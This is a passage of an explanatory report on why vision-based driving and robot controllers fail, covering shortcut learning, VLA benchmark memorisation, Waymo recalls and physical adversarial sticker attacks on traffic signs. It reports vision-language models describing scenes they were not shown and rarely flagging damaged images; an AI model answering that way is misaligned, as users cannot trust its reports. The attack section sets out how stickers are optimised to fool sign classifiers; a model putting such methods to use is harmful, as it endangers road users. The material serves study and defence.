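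ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, made this mistake on a real highway. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes how the network learned to imitate his driving on less than two miles of road. In the low-resolution camera image, the grass of the median formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle and the more he had to steer right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to the correct steering direction.

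Pomerleau found the problem by plotting the network's weights. The connections from the upper corners of the image were strong, while the centre and bottom had little influence. He then compared the network's steering with a person's on 180 test images. The average steering error more than doubled on the 32 images with a guardrail on the left side of the road.

The network drove for about four miles on a road with no guardrails and little traffic. When the vehicle started across a bridge, where concrete barriers replaced the grass along the edge, it swerved sharply and the safety driver had to intervene. The network had lost the grass it had been steering by, although the lane markings were still in view. It did not swerve because it mistook the bridge for an obstacle.

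Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have solved the problem. He argued that the grass is a good guide for many miles of highway, so a network lowers its total error by using it, even though this causes large errors on the few images that show a bridge. Adding random speckle to the training images made the steering worse, because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. Painting false objects into three quarters of the training images, mostly near the edges, worked. The retrained network relied mainly on the left lane line, crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles, until it could not handle a change in the road's width.

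Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* is based on Pomerleau's recollection 25 years later. It places the drive on city streets, whereas the thesis specifies a four-lane divided highway, but the two accounts agree about the grass and the bridge. The thesis is the better source because it was written soon after the drive and includes the measurements.

### Backgrounds, textures and new places

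Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that even networks larger than the tiny ALVINN, trained on more data, often fail to learn better cues. In their first, deliberately simple example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions.

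At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement can't show which one the network learned. The network's structure also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way.

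Models that classify photographs often use the surroundings as a shortcut. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image-labelling service gave "cow" as its top label for a cow in a pasture, with a score of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

They then measured the effect of a new location using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that biologists set up to take a picture when an animal's heat or movement triggers them. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a standard classifier on 13,553 images from ten locations, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine locations not in the training data. The table shows the share of images labeled incorrectly, excluding images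 without animals.

| Input to the classifier | Known locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Animal cropped out by hand-drawn box | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Both groups contained the same species in similar proportions, so the classifier was not failing on unknown animals. Cropping away most of the background halved the difference, as expected if the network had associated animals with particular backgrounds. But even after cropping, errors more than doubled at new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between traps, and a crop retains some background, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from shortcuts. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reported that accuracy sometimes collapses in new regions, where unfamiliar species add to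 the problem.

Surface texture can mislead a network in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Earlier experiments they review found that such networks depend heavily on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. A controller that relied on texture alone could not distinguish an underpass from an overpass.

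Some shortcuts are too subtle for a person to notice. The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* describes a 2021 MIT study that covered up more and more of an image to find the smallest piece that still produced a confident answer. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, stayed confident with 95 percent of the image missing, though people could not make sense of what was left. Networks also used patterns of sky or image edges to identify traffic lights and street signs. Those patterns do predict the label within the dataset, so an ordinary accuracy test counts the answers as correct.

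### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

A network may also have learned to recognize an object only from the angles at which people photograph it. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, and rendered them against a plain background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that labels 77 percent of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. It scored 83 percent on ordinary views of the 3D models, so the rendering itself did not make the objects hard to recognize.

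The researchers then placed each object at random positions and rotations. For the median object, the classifier was right in 3.09 percent of poses. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Turning an object as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose could produce a wrong answer. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference.

The 3 percent figure is not an error rate for traffic, because random rotation turns most buses upside down or on their side. Random positioning also put many objects much further from the camera than they were in the ordinary views. Correct answers were concentrated among the closer objects, so small size probably caused some of the errors, rather than strange angles. The sensitivity to small rotations is more worrying for a car, because vehicles on a slope, in a ditch or halfway through a turn are rotated about that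 far from their usual angle.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether other networks failed on the same images. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, 99.9 percent also misled AlexNet and 99.4 percent misled ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of this overlap would occur by chance, because a network that fails on about 97 percent of random poses will also fail on most of the poses that mislead another network. The same poses misled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, 75.5 percent of the time, which is better evidence of a common weakness.

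The paper mentions the fatal crash near Williston as a possible case of an unusual view, which would fit, since that car's classifier was trained on the rear ends of vehicles.

### Driving questions answered without the picture

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, are newer than these classifiers and have trained on far more varied material. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models use the image at all when answering questions about traffic. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about what is in a scene, what will happen next and what the car should do. They ran 12 models on clean images, on images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a splashed lens, and with no image.

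The models performed about as well without an image as with a clean one. They produced plausible descriptions of scenes they had not been shown, and common scoring methods, including grading by another language model, often failed to penalise this. The models rarely mentioned that an image was damaged unless asked directly.

Part of the explanation is that the answers to the questions are unbalanced. In DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built their benchmark, "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next movement. A program that always gives that answer would get that score without any camera input, and training on such data rewards a model for doing the same. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for this reason. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025)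 also warns about this bias.

A model's score with images therefore means little until we subtract its score without them. If a model gets 80 percent with images and 78 percent without, the images have added two points. The comparison shows that a good score doesn't prove a model uses the images. It can't establish that the model ignores images when it has them, since it might then reach the same answers by a different route.

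GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, also confused position in the picture with position in the world. When asked which way a pedestrian was heading, it answered "turn left" because the person was moving towards the left of the frame, but the question was about the person's own course. It misjudged which way cars were facing for similar reasons. Xie and colleagues write that people can answer these questions correctly. This confusion would also be a serious error on a sloping approach to a bridge.

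The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. They answered questions about single frames and did not drive, so the study doesn't measure how often a car would act wrongly. To make sure that a single image held enough information, Xie and colleagues preferred frames that GPT-4o could interpret, which favoured that model somewhat.

### Robot arms and a moved camera

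Vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, have been tested more directly. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up and moves household objects. Several models succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one factor at a time in these tasks: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the noise in the image, or the layout of the objects.

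Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose lowered scores the most. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest of the ten models, fell from 97.1 percent to 59.7 percent when the camera moved and to 37.2 percent when the arm started from a different pose. UniVLA fell from 95.2 percent to 4.3 percent when the camera moved. New backgrounds lowered the better models' scores much less.

The layout tests suggest that several models had learned a rule much like the one for stars and moons. Adding objects to the table hardly affected their performance, but moving the target object reduced it sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is rather than learned to recognise it.

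Rewording the instructions also had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which could mean that the model could interpret the new wording or that it wasn't using the instruction. To test this, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. The model's success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and it fell substantially only on the long, multi-step tasks. They also replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. If a scene in training always comes with the same task, a network can identify the task from the image alone, so using the instruction doesn't improve its performance in training.

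*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another modified version of the benchmark, reaches the same conclusion and attributes scores above 90 percent largely to "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set".

Some of these findings no longer hold for newer models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an overall LIBERO-Plus score of 84.6 percent for π0.5, the successor to the π0 model that Fei and colleagues tested, compared with 71.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to the current camera view instead of in fixed room coordinates. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8 percent overall. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the two 2026 designs and three earlier ones, and omits image noise.

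| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| The same without a wrist camera (Fei and colleagues) | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 |
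| *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 58.4 |

Changes to the starting pose are no longer a general weakness. Every model in the 2025 study failed on them, but *ΔWAM* now succeeds 96.2 percent of the time. Models still have more trouble with moved cameras. On that test, *ΔWAM* does about as well as OpenVLA-OFT did a year earlier, and it does worse when the layout changes. Its best competitor reaches about 76 percent with a moved camera. The model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* came fourth of 14 overall but succeeded in only 9.8 percent of attempts when the camera moved.

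Such gaps don't show in overall scores. The unweighted average of *ΔWAM*'s seven categories would be only 84 percent even with a perfect result on image noise. The reported 87.8 percent pools all attempts, so it must give more weight to the categories in which the model does well.

The high scores on reworded instructions are also ambiguous. A model that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, so the 91.2 percent score could come from a model that understands them fully or not at all. Changing the target, as in the tomato sauce test, would distinguish these cases.

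The camera scores call for similar caution, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, which films from outside the robot. Many of these robots also have a wrist camera, and its view stays the same. Fei and colleagues found that, with the scene camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 16.8 percent and the version with one scored 59.7 percent. When they blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts.

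*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore treats the wrist view as a shortcut and masks it throughout, in simulation and on a real robot with its camera in a new place. Relying on the wrist camera is sensible for a robot that always has a working one, but a car has no equivalent. All its cameras are fixed to the same body, so every view changes together when the car tips forward into an underpass or when a company installs the same network in a taller van.

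### How human errors compare

People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. Students who memorise a chapter can do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding it. People also recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, and optical illusions fool nearly everyone. One could object that all learning involves shortcuts and that it is unfair to hold them against machines.

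People cope much better than networks when a cue disappears, although the objection is right about where shortcuts come from. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which missing context affected human judgments much less than those of networks. A driver who has been half-consciously steering by the grass verge does not swerve when it ends at a bridge, because the lane lines, the barrier and the car in front all show where the road goes. ALVINN's camera also showed the lane lines, but the network had given them too little weight to steer by.

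Networks can also use cues that mean nothing to a person, such as the scraps of image in the MIT study, which nobody reviewing a dataset by eye would find. The models in DriveBench described traffic when shown a black screen, where a person would normally say that there is nothing to see.

The overlap is harder to judge with illusions. A dark shadow across the road may briefly look solid to a driver as well as to a network. But a vision-language model may answer a question about a famous illusion correctly only because it has read about it. The HallusionBench benchmark separates errors that come from the picture from those that come from the model's expectations about language. Without that separation, the same score could reflect human-like vision or memorized text.

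Low sun and fog impair both drivers and driver-assistance systems, so a driver is least able to catch the system's mistakes when these conditions cause them. Other mistakes happen in scenes that look easy to a person. If the system swerves where a grass verge ends at a bridge, an attentive driver can easily correct it, as Pomerleau's safety driver did, but would find it hard to anticipate. The same swerve is also likely to recur at that bridge in every car that runs the same network.

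## Objects recognized correctly but given the wrong meaning

A network can use valid visual cues to label a stop sign correctly and still make the car stop where it shouldn't. For example, a car that stops for a stop sign pictured on a billboard has made a semantic error, because the picture, unlike a sign on a pole at a junction, is not an order to drivers. Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing between the sensor and the brake establishes whether the sign applies to the road the car is on.

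### Four reported cases

In a Tesla driver's video, the car brakes for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. A person sees the frame around the picture and the text beside it, notices that there is no junction, and drives on. Size is another clue. A standard American stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide. If the printed one is 3 metres wide and 120 metres away, it looks as large as a real sign at 30 metres, and a network that judges distance by familiar size will estimate that it is 30 metres away. The error should show up as the car moves, because after another 15 metres a real sign would look twice as large, but the printed one would look only 14 percent larger.

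In the second case, a 2021 clip shows a Tesla on a highway behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. The car's display draws one traffic light after another, and they seem to fly off the truck towards the car. The software probably treats traffic lights as stationary, so it keeps placing a new one wherever the truck is. The car does not visibly brake. A person can see that the lights are cargo because they travel with the truck. Engineers cannot program the car to ignore all unlit lights, because California requires drivers to treat a signal that has lost power like a stop sign.

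Researchers have rebuilt both scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a simulated car drives past billboards picturing stop signs and meets a truck carrying a traffic light. Its planner stops the car at the point on the route nearest to any stop sign it detects. The simulation therefore shows what happens when a car makes this mistake, but not how often real cars make it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same two scenes, so the two studies are not independent evidence that such errors are common.

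In July 2021 another Tesla owner, Jordan Nelson, posted a video of a low, yellowish moon ahead of his car. The display kept showing a yellow traffic light, and he wrote that the car kept trying to slow down. This is an error of category rather than meaning, because the moon is not a traffic light, but the same context would have corrected it. The moon is about half a degree wide, the same apparent size as a 30-centimetre traffic-light lens 34 metres away. A car travelling at 65 mph would pass a real light at that distance in little more than a second, whereas the moon stays ahead for minutes without appearing to grow.

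These three clips are weak evidence about causes. Each shows one car on one drive, without the vehicle's log. Viewers can see what appeared on the display, but they cannot rule out that the car slowed for some other reason or tell how many cars passed similar scenes without trouble. The software has also changed since.

The fourth case concerns how software labelled an image, not how a car behaved. In 2017 Cognata, which makes driving simulators, released a camera image of a van with a photograph of cyclists on its back. Image-recognition software had marked the cyclists as real. A person notices that they are flat, move exactly as the van does and have wheels that do not touch the road. The photograph was not meant to deceive the software, unlike a false pedestrian projected onto a road.

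Other sensors would help with some of these cases more than others. A lidar would show a flat door where the camera network detected cyclists, and nothing where the network detected a traffic light in the sky. A real stop sign is as flat as a printed one, however, so the lidar would have to tell them apart by size and mounting. The traffic light on the truck is real, so the lidar would confirm that there is a solid object where the camera detects it.

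### Why the confidence score stays high

A detector's score estimates how likely it is that the marked part of the image shows a certain kind of object. The planner needs a different probability:

P(the car must stop) = P(this is a stop sign) × P(the sign applies to this lane, given that it is one)

The chance that a car must stop for a detected stop sign is the chance that the detection is correct multiplied by the chance that the sign applies to the car. In ordinary driving data, the second factor is close to 1 for a sign facing the car beside its lane, so a system that ignores this factor performs almost as well in training and ordinary tests. For a stop sign pictured on a billboard, the first factor might be 0.98 and the second 0.01, so the chance that the car must stop is about 1 percent. A system that uses only the detector's score would estimate it at 98 percent.

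A stricter threshold makes the car less safe, because the score falls when an object is hard to see. A real stop sign that is faded and half hidden by a branch might score 0.70. Any threshold high enough to reject the clean, well-lit picture on the billboard will also reject this sign, and the car will drive through a junction where it should have stopped.

Methods that look for unfamiliar inputs can fail for a similar reason if they examine objects one at a time. The training data contain many trucks and traffic lights, and only their combination is unusual. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that existing detectors cannot reason about such scenes and proposes language models for the task. However, in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal,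 calling it a safety reminder. That description is reasonable, but it leaves out the hazard, which exists only for a car that may obey the sign.

### Why nobody can list the combinations

A car cannot be trained on every misleading scene, because people keep printing, carrying and parking things in new places. Even a short list of 50 kinds of object that a car must obey or avoid, 40 places where a copy might turn up, such as a truck bed, a shop window or a T-shirt, and 25 kinds of road gives 50,000 combinations. A simulator could work through that many, but the list would remain incomplete.

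General rules cover more cases than examples do, but they need exceptions. A rule to ignore every sign and signal attached to a vehicle would handle the truck. It would also make the car ignore the stop sign that swings out from a school bus and the portable lights on trailers that control traffic at road works. Engineers can add exceptions for both, but then they need another for a school bus that is being towed. People don't need such a list because they work out who put the sign there and for whom.

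Controllers can also misinterpret other people's gestures and improvised arrangements. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that developers will have to solve its endless what-ifs as they arise. According to *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo told CBS News that it provides over half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips comes up about every two weeks.

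### Flooded roads, school buses and closed lanes

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and the company has recalled them several times over scenes where the sensors captured much of the relevant information. Such a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars drive. NHTSA publishes the recall notices, but Waymo writes the descriptions of what went wrong.

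Waymo's flooding recall concerns cars that detect floodwater but make the wrong decision about it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles that might "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

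The car had detected the danger but responded to it wrongly. Its perception was incomplete, since cameras and lidar usually can't measure the depth of muddy water. Slowing down reduces the risk of skidding on shallow water, but not the risk of stalling or floating in deep water. A driver who cannot judge the depth may check how much of the kerb is still visible, or turn round. Underpasses often flood because rain collects where the road dips, so a car may be wrong to continue even if it has correctly worked out that the bridge is high enough.

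Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the notice on 6 May. In a statement to Traffic Technology Today, it described flooded lanes on faster roads as "an area of improvement" and promised additional software safeguards. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the restrictions had not been enough.

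In December 2025, Waymo recalled driverless cars that, when stopped or stopping for a school bus, sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software had detected the bus but chosen the wrong response. According to the explanation quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and while yielding, it could conclude that the car was in the way and should move.

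This error was hard to fix. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that officials in the Austin school district counted at least five violations after the update meant to prevent them. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed.

The construction-zone recall involves both perception and decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 incidents. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the signs. This is a failure of perception, but "recognise" could mean that the software missed a sign entirely or detected it without connecting it to the ramp.

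The other seven incidents happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. A lidar can locate a nearby cone to within centimetres, but the car must also understand that the row of cones closes the lane. US federal guidance allows crews to place cones up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a closed lane on a 65 mph road, which leaves gaps many times wider than a car on a map of free space. People don't drive through these gaps because they know what the cones are for.

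Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes can look identical from outside the car. Suppose a planner multiplies the probability that a lane is closed by the penalty for entering a closed lane, then compares the result with a penalty of 8 for staying behind a hazard in its own lane.

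| Situation | Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Stays in its lane |
| Zone not recognised | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Drives between the cones |
| Wrong priorities | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Drives between the cones |

The numbers are invented, and a planner trained on data may not contain an explicit penalty like this one. But the example shows why a video of a car passing between cones is not enough to determine which fault the car had. An engineer could look up the probability in the log, if the system records one.

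Waymo addressed both faults by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, which limits the harm when recognition is uncertain. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which could prevent a repeat of the Phoenix incidents even if a car misses the sign, and gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that enters a closed area anyway.

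Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo robotaxi in May, told CBS News that there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, and the car "sped up" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). His account is anecdotal, but it fits Waymo's description of the defect in the recall notice, which is that cars entered such zones and drove through them at speed.

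### The California freeway bar

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's notice. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo restricted its operations to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026).

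On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, and it announced the order six days later. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It cited two recent incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break.

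Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. He found his first one confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake. Passing was wrong here because the patrol cars were deliberately closing the road, though it is often the right response to a slow vehicle with free space beside it. The footage does not show whether the software failed to identify the cars as police or identified them and misjudged the manoeuvre.

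The DMV will keep the bar in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The company said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and it suspended driverless freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributes these incidents to unusual circumstances and says it is still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

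### An officer the car could no longer see

The other November recall concerns junctions where people direct traffic by hand, and it followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the most detailed account, but it is a car-news site's paraphrase of the filing, so the details are less certain than those in the notices above. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

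A shorter account in The Straits Times agrees on the main point, that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. The car had therefore recognised the signal and responded correctly, but it had no reason to keep waiting once the officer was hidden. In the simple closed-loop scheme, perception computes its estimate from the current image alone, x̂ = h(o), and that image does not contain an order from someone who is now out of sight. The system has to retain the order from earlier images and cancel it only when someone gives a new one.

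A person would keep waiting and would infer that the officer had a reason for stopping them. Here the officer may well have been able to see the vehicle that the robotaxi could not. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. In late 2025, according to BGR, the company claimed 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 91 percent fewer with serious injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives these claims some outside support, since the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.

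A good crash record is compatible with the DMV's decision. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, so they don't count as crashes. But when a car enters a closed lane at speed, workers' safety depends on the car detecting every one of them in time. Waymo's freeway record is also recent and has gaps, since the company began public freeway service in November 2025 and has suspended it twice. The construction-zone notice lists incidents but not freeway miles, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do.

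## Stickers, projections and written signs meant to deceive

Security researchers have built objects to test how easily they can mislead a vision-based controller, whereas the stop sign on the billboard and the cyclists on the van were not meant to fool a car. An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a model err. Its maker can try many alterations and keep the most harmful, so a successful attack is a worst case rather than a typical one.

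### Searching for the worst change

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change d to the image that makes the loss large:

maximize L(f(x + d), y) over all allowed d

The limits on d, the change to the image, might be that no pixel changes by more than 1 percent, or that only the surface of a sign changes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimizes the loss for that answer instead of maximizing the loss for the correct one.

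Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. In a much simplified model, the score is the sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel randomly goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.003. If an attacker instead raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights by the same amount, the changes all add together and the score rises by 1, about 300 times as far.

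A physical attack has to work under harder conditions. The car sees the altered object from changing distances and angles and in whatever light there is. Printers cannot reproduce every color, cameras blur fine detail, and the attacker does not control the background. The attacker therefore looks for one change that works on average over many views v of the object:

maximize the average over v of L(f(v(x + d)), y)

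### Altered stop signs

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti and to make a classifier label the sign as a speed limit. In the laboratory test, they photographed the sign from 15 fixed combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, they filmed it with a smartphone on a car approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit they chose.

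| Alteration | Classifier's training signs | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | German, with American stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |

Movement did not consistently weaken the attack. The abstract stickers fooled one classifier less often in the drive-by test than in the stationary test and fooled the other more often, but with so few images both differences may be due to chance.

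The conditions also favored the attackers. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers, which they had built themselves, and they cropped each image by hand to frame the sign as the attack required. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the attackers' chosen label in about 70 percent of images on one classifier and 60 percent on the other. The experiments did not test how a car would respond to these labels.

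A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that detectors, which do both, were not fooled by the altered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes this as part of a longer dispute in which one group would claim that physical attacks were impractical and another would soon demonstrate one. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

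### Most published attacks fail on production cars

An attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They tried three published methods of hiding a sign, including one from Eykholt's group. Because carmakers keep their software secret, the researchers designed the stickers using two publicly available networks and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

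Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and network. The researchers ran each combination three times. In 28 of the 30, the car recognized the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for attacks transferred between models.

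The other two combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Despite the low average, an attacker who knew the car's model could therefore choose a method that works on it. The tests were also limited, because Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the three methods without public code and drove at only 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

### Cars that remember a sign

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars stored signs they had detected. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Their systems store a sign with its location until the car passes that spot, however long that takes. The robotaxi that moved off when traffic hid the police officer needed to store the officer's orders in a similar way.

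Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to recognize and store a sign, and suppose the attack works in each stretch with probability p. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, but a false sign has to register only once:

P(the real sign stays hidden) = pᵐ

P(the false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

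If p is 50 percent and there are five stretches, the first probability is about 3 percent and the second about 97 percent. Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on a network that the attacker knew fully. The method from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was only 6.6 percent.

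The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which probably exaggerates the difference. Light that helps a sticker work at 20 metres is likely to help at 15 metres too, so a hiding attack that works on one stretch is more likely than average to work on the next.

Memory also cannot fully explain why attacks failed on production cars, though Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor. The stickers fooled only one car, which had a memory for stop signs, and the only car that showed no such memory resisted all six attacks. The cars' networks may differ too much from the public ones used to design the stickers.

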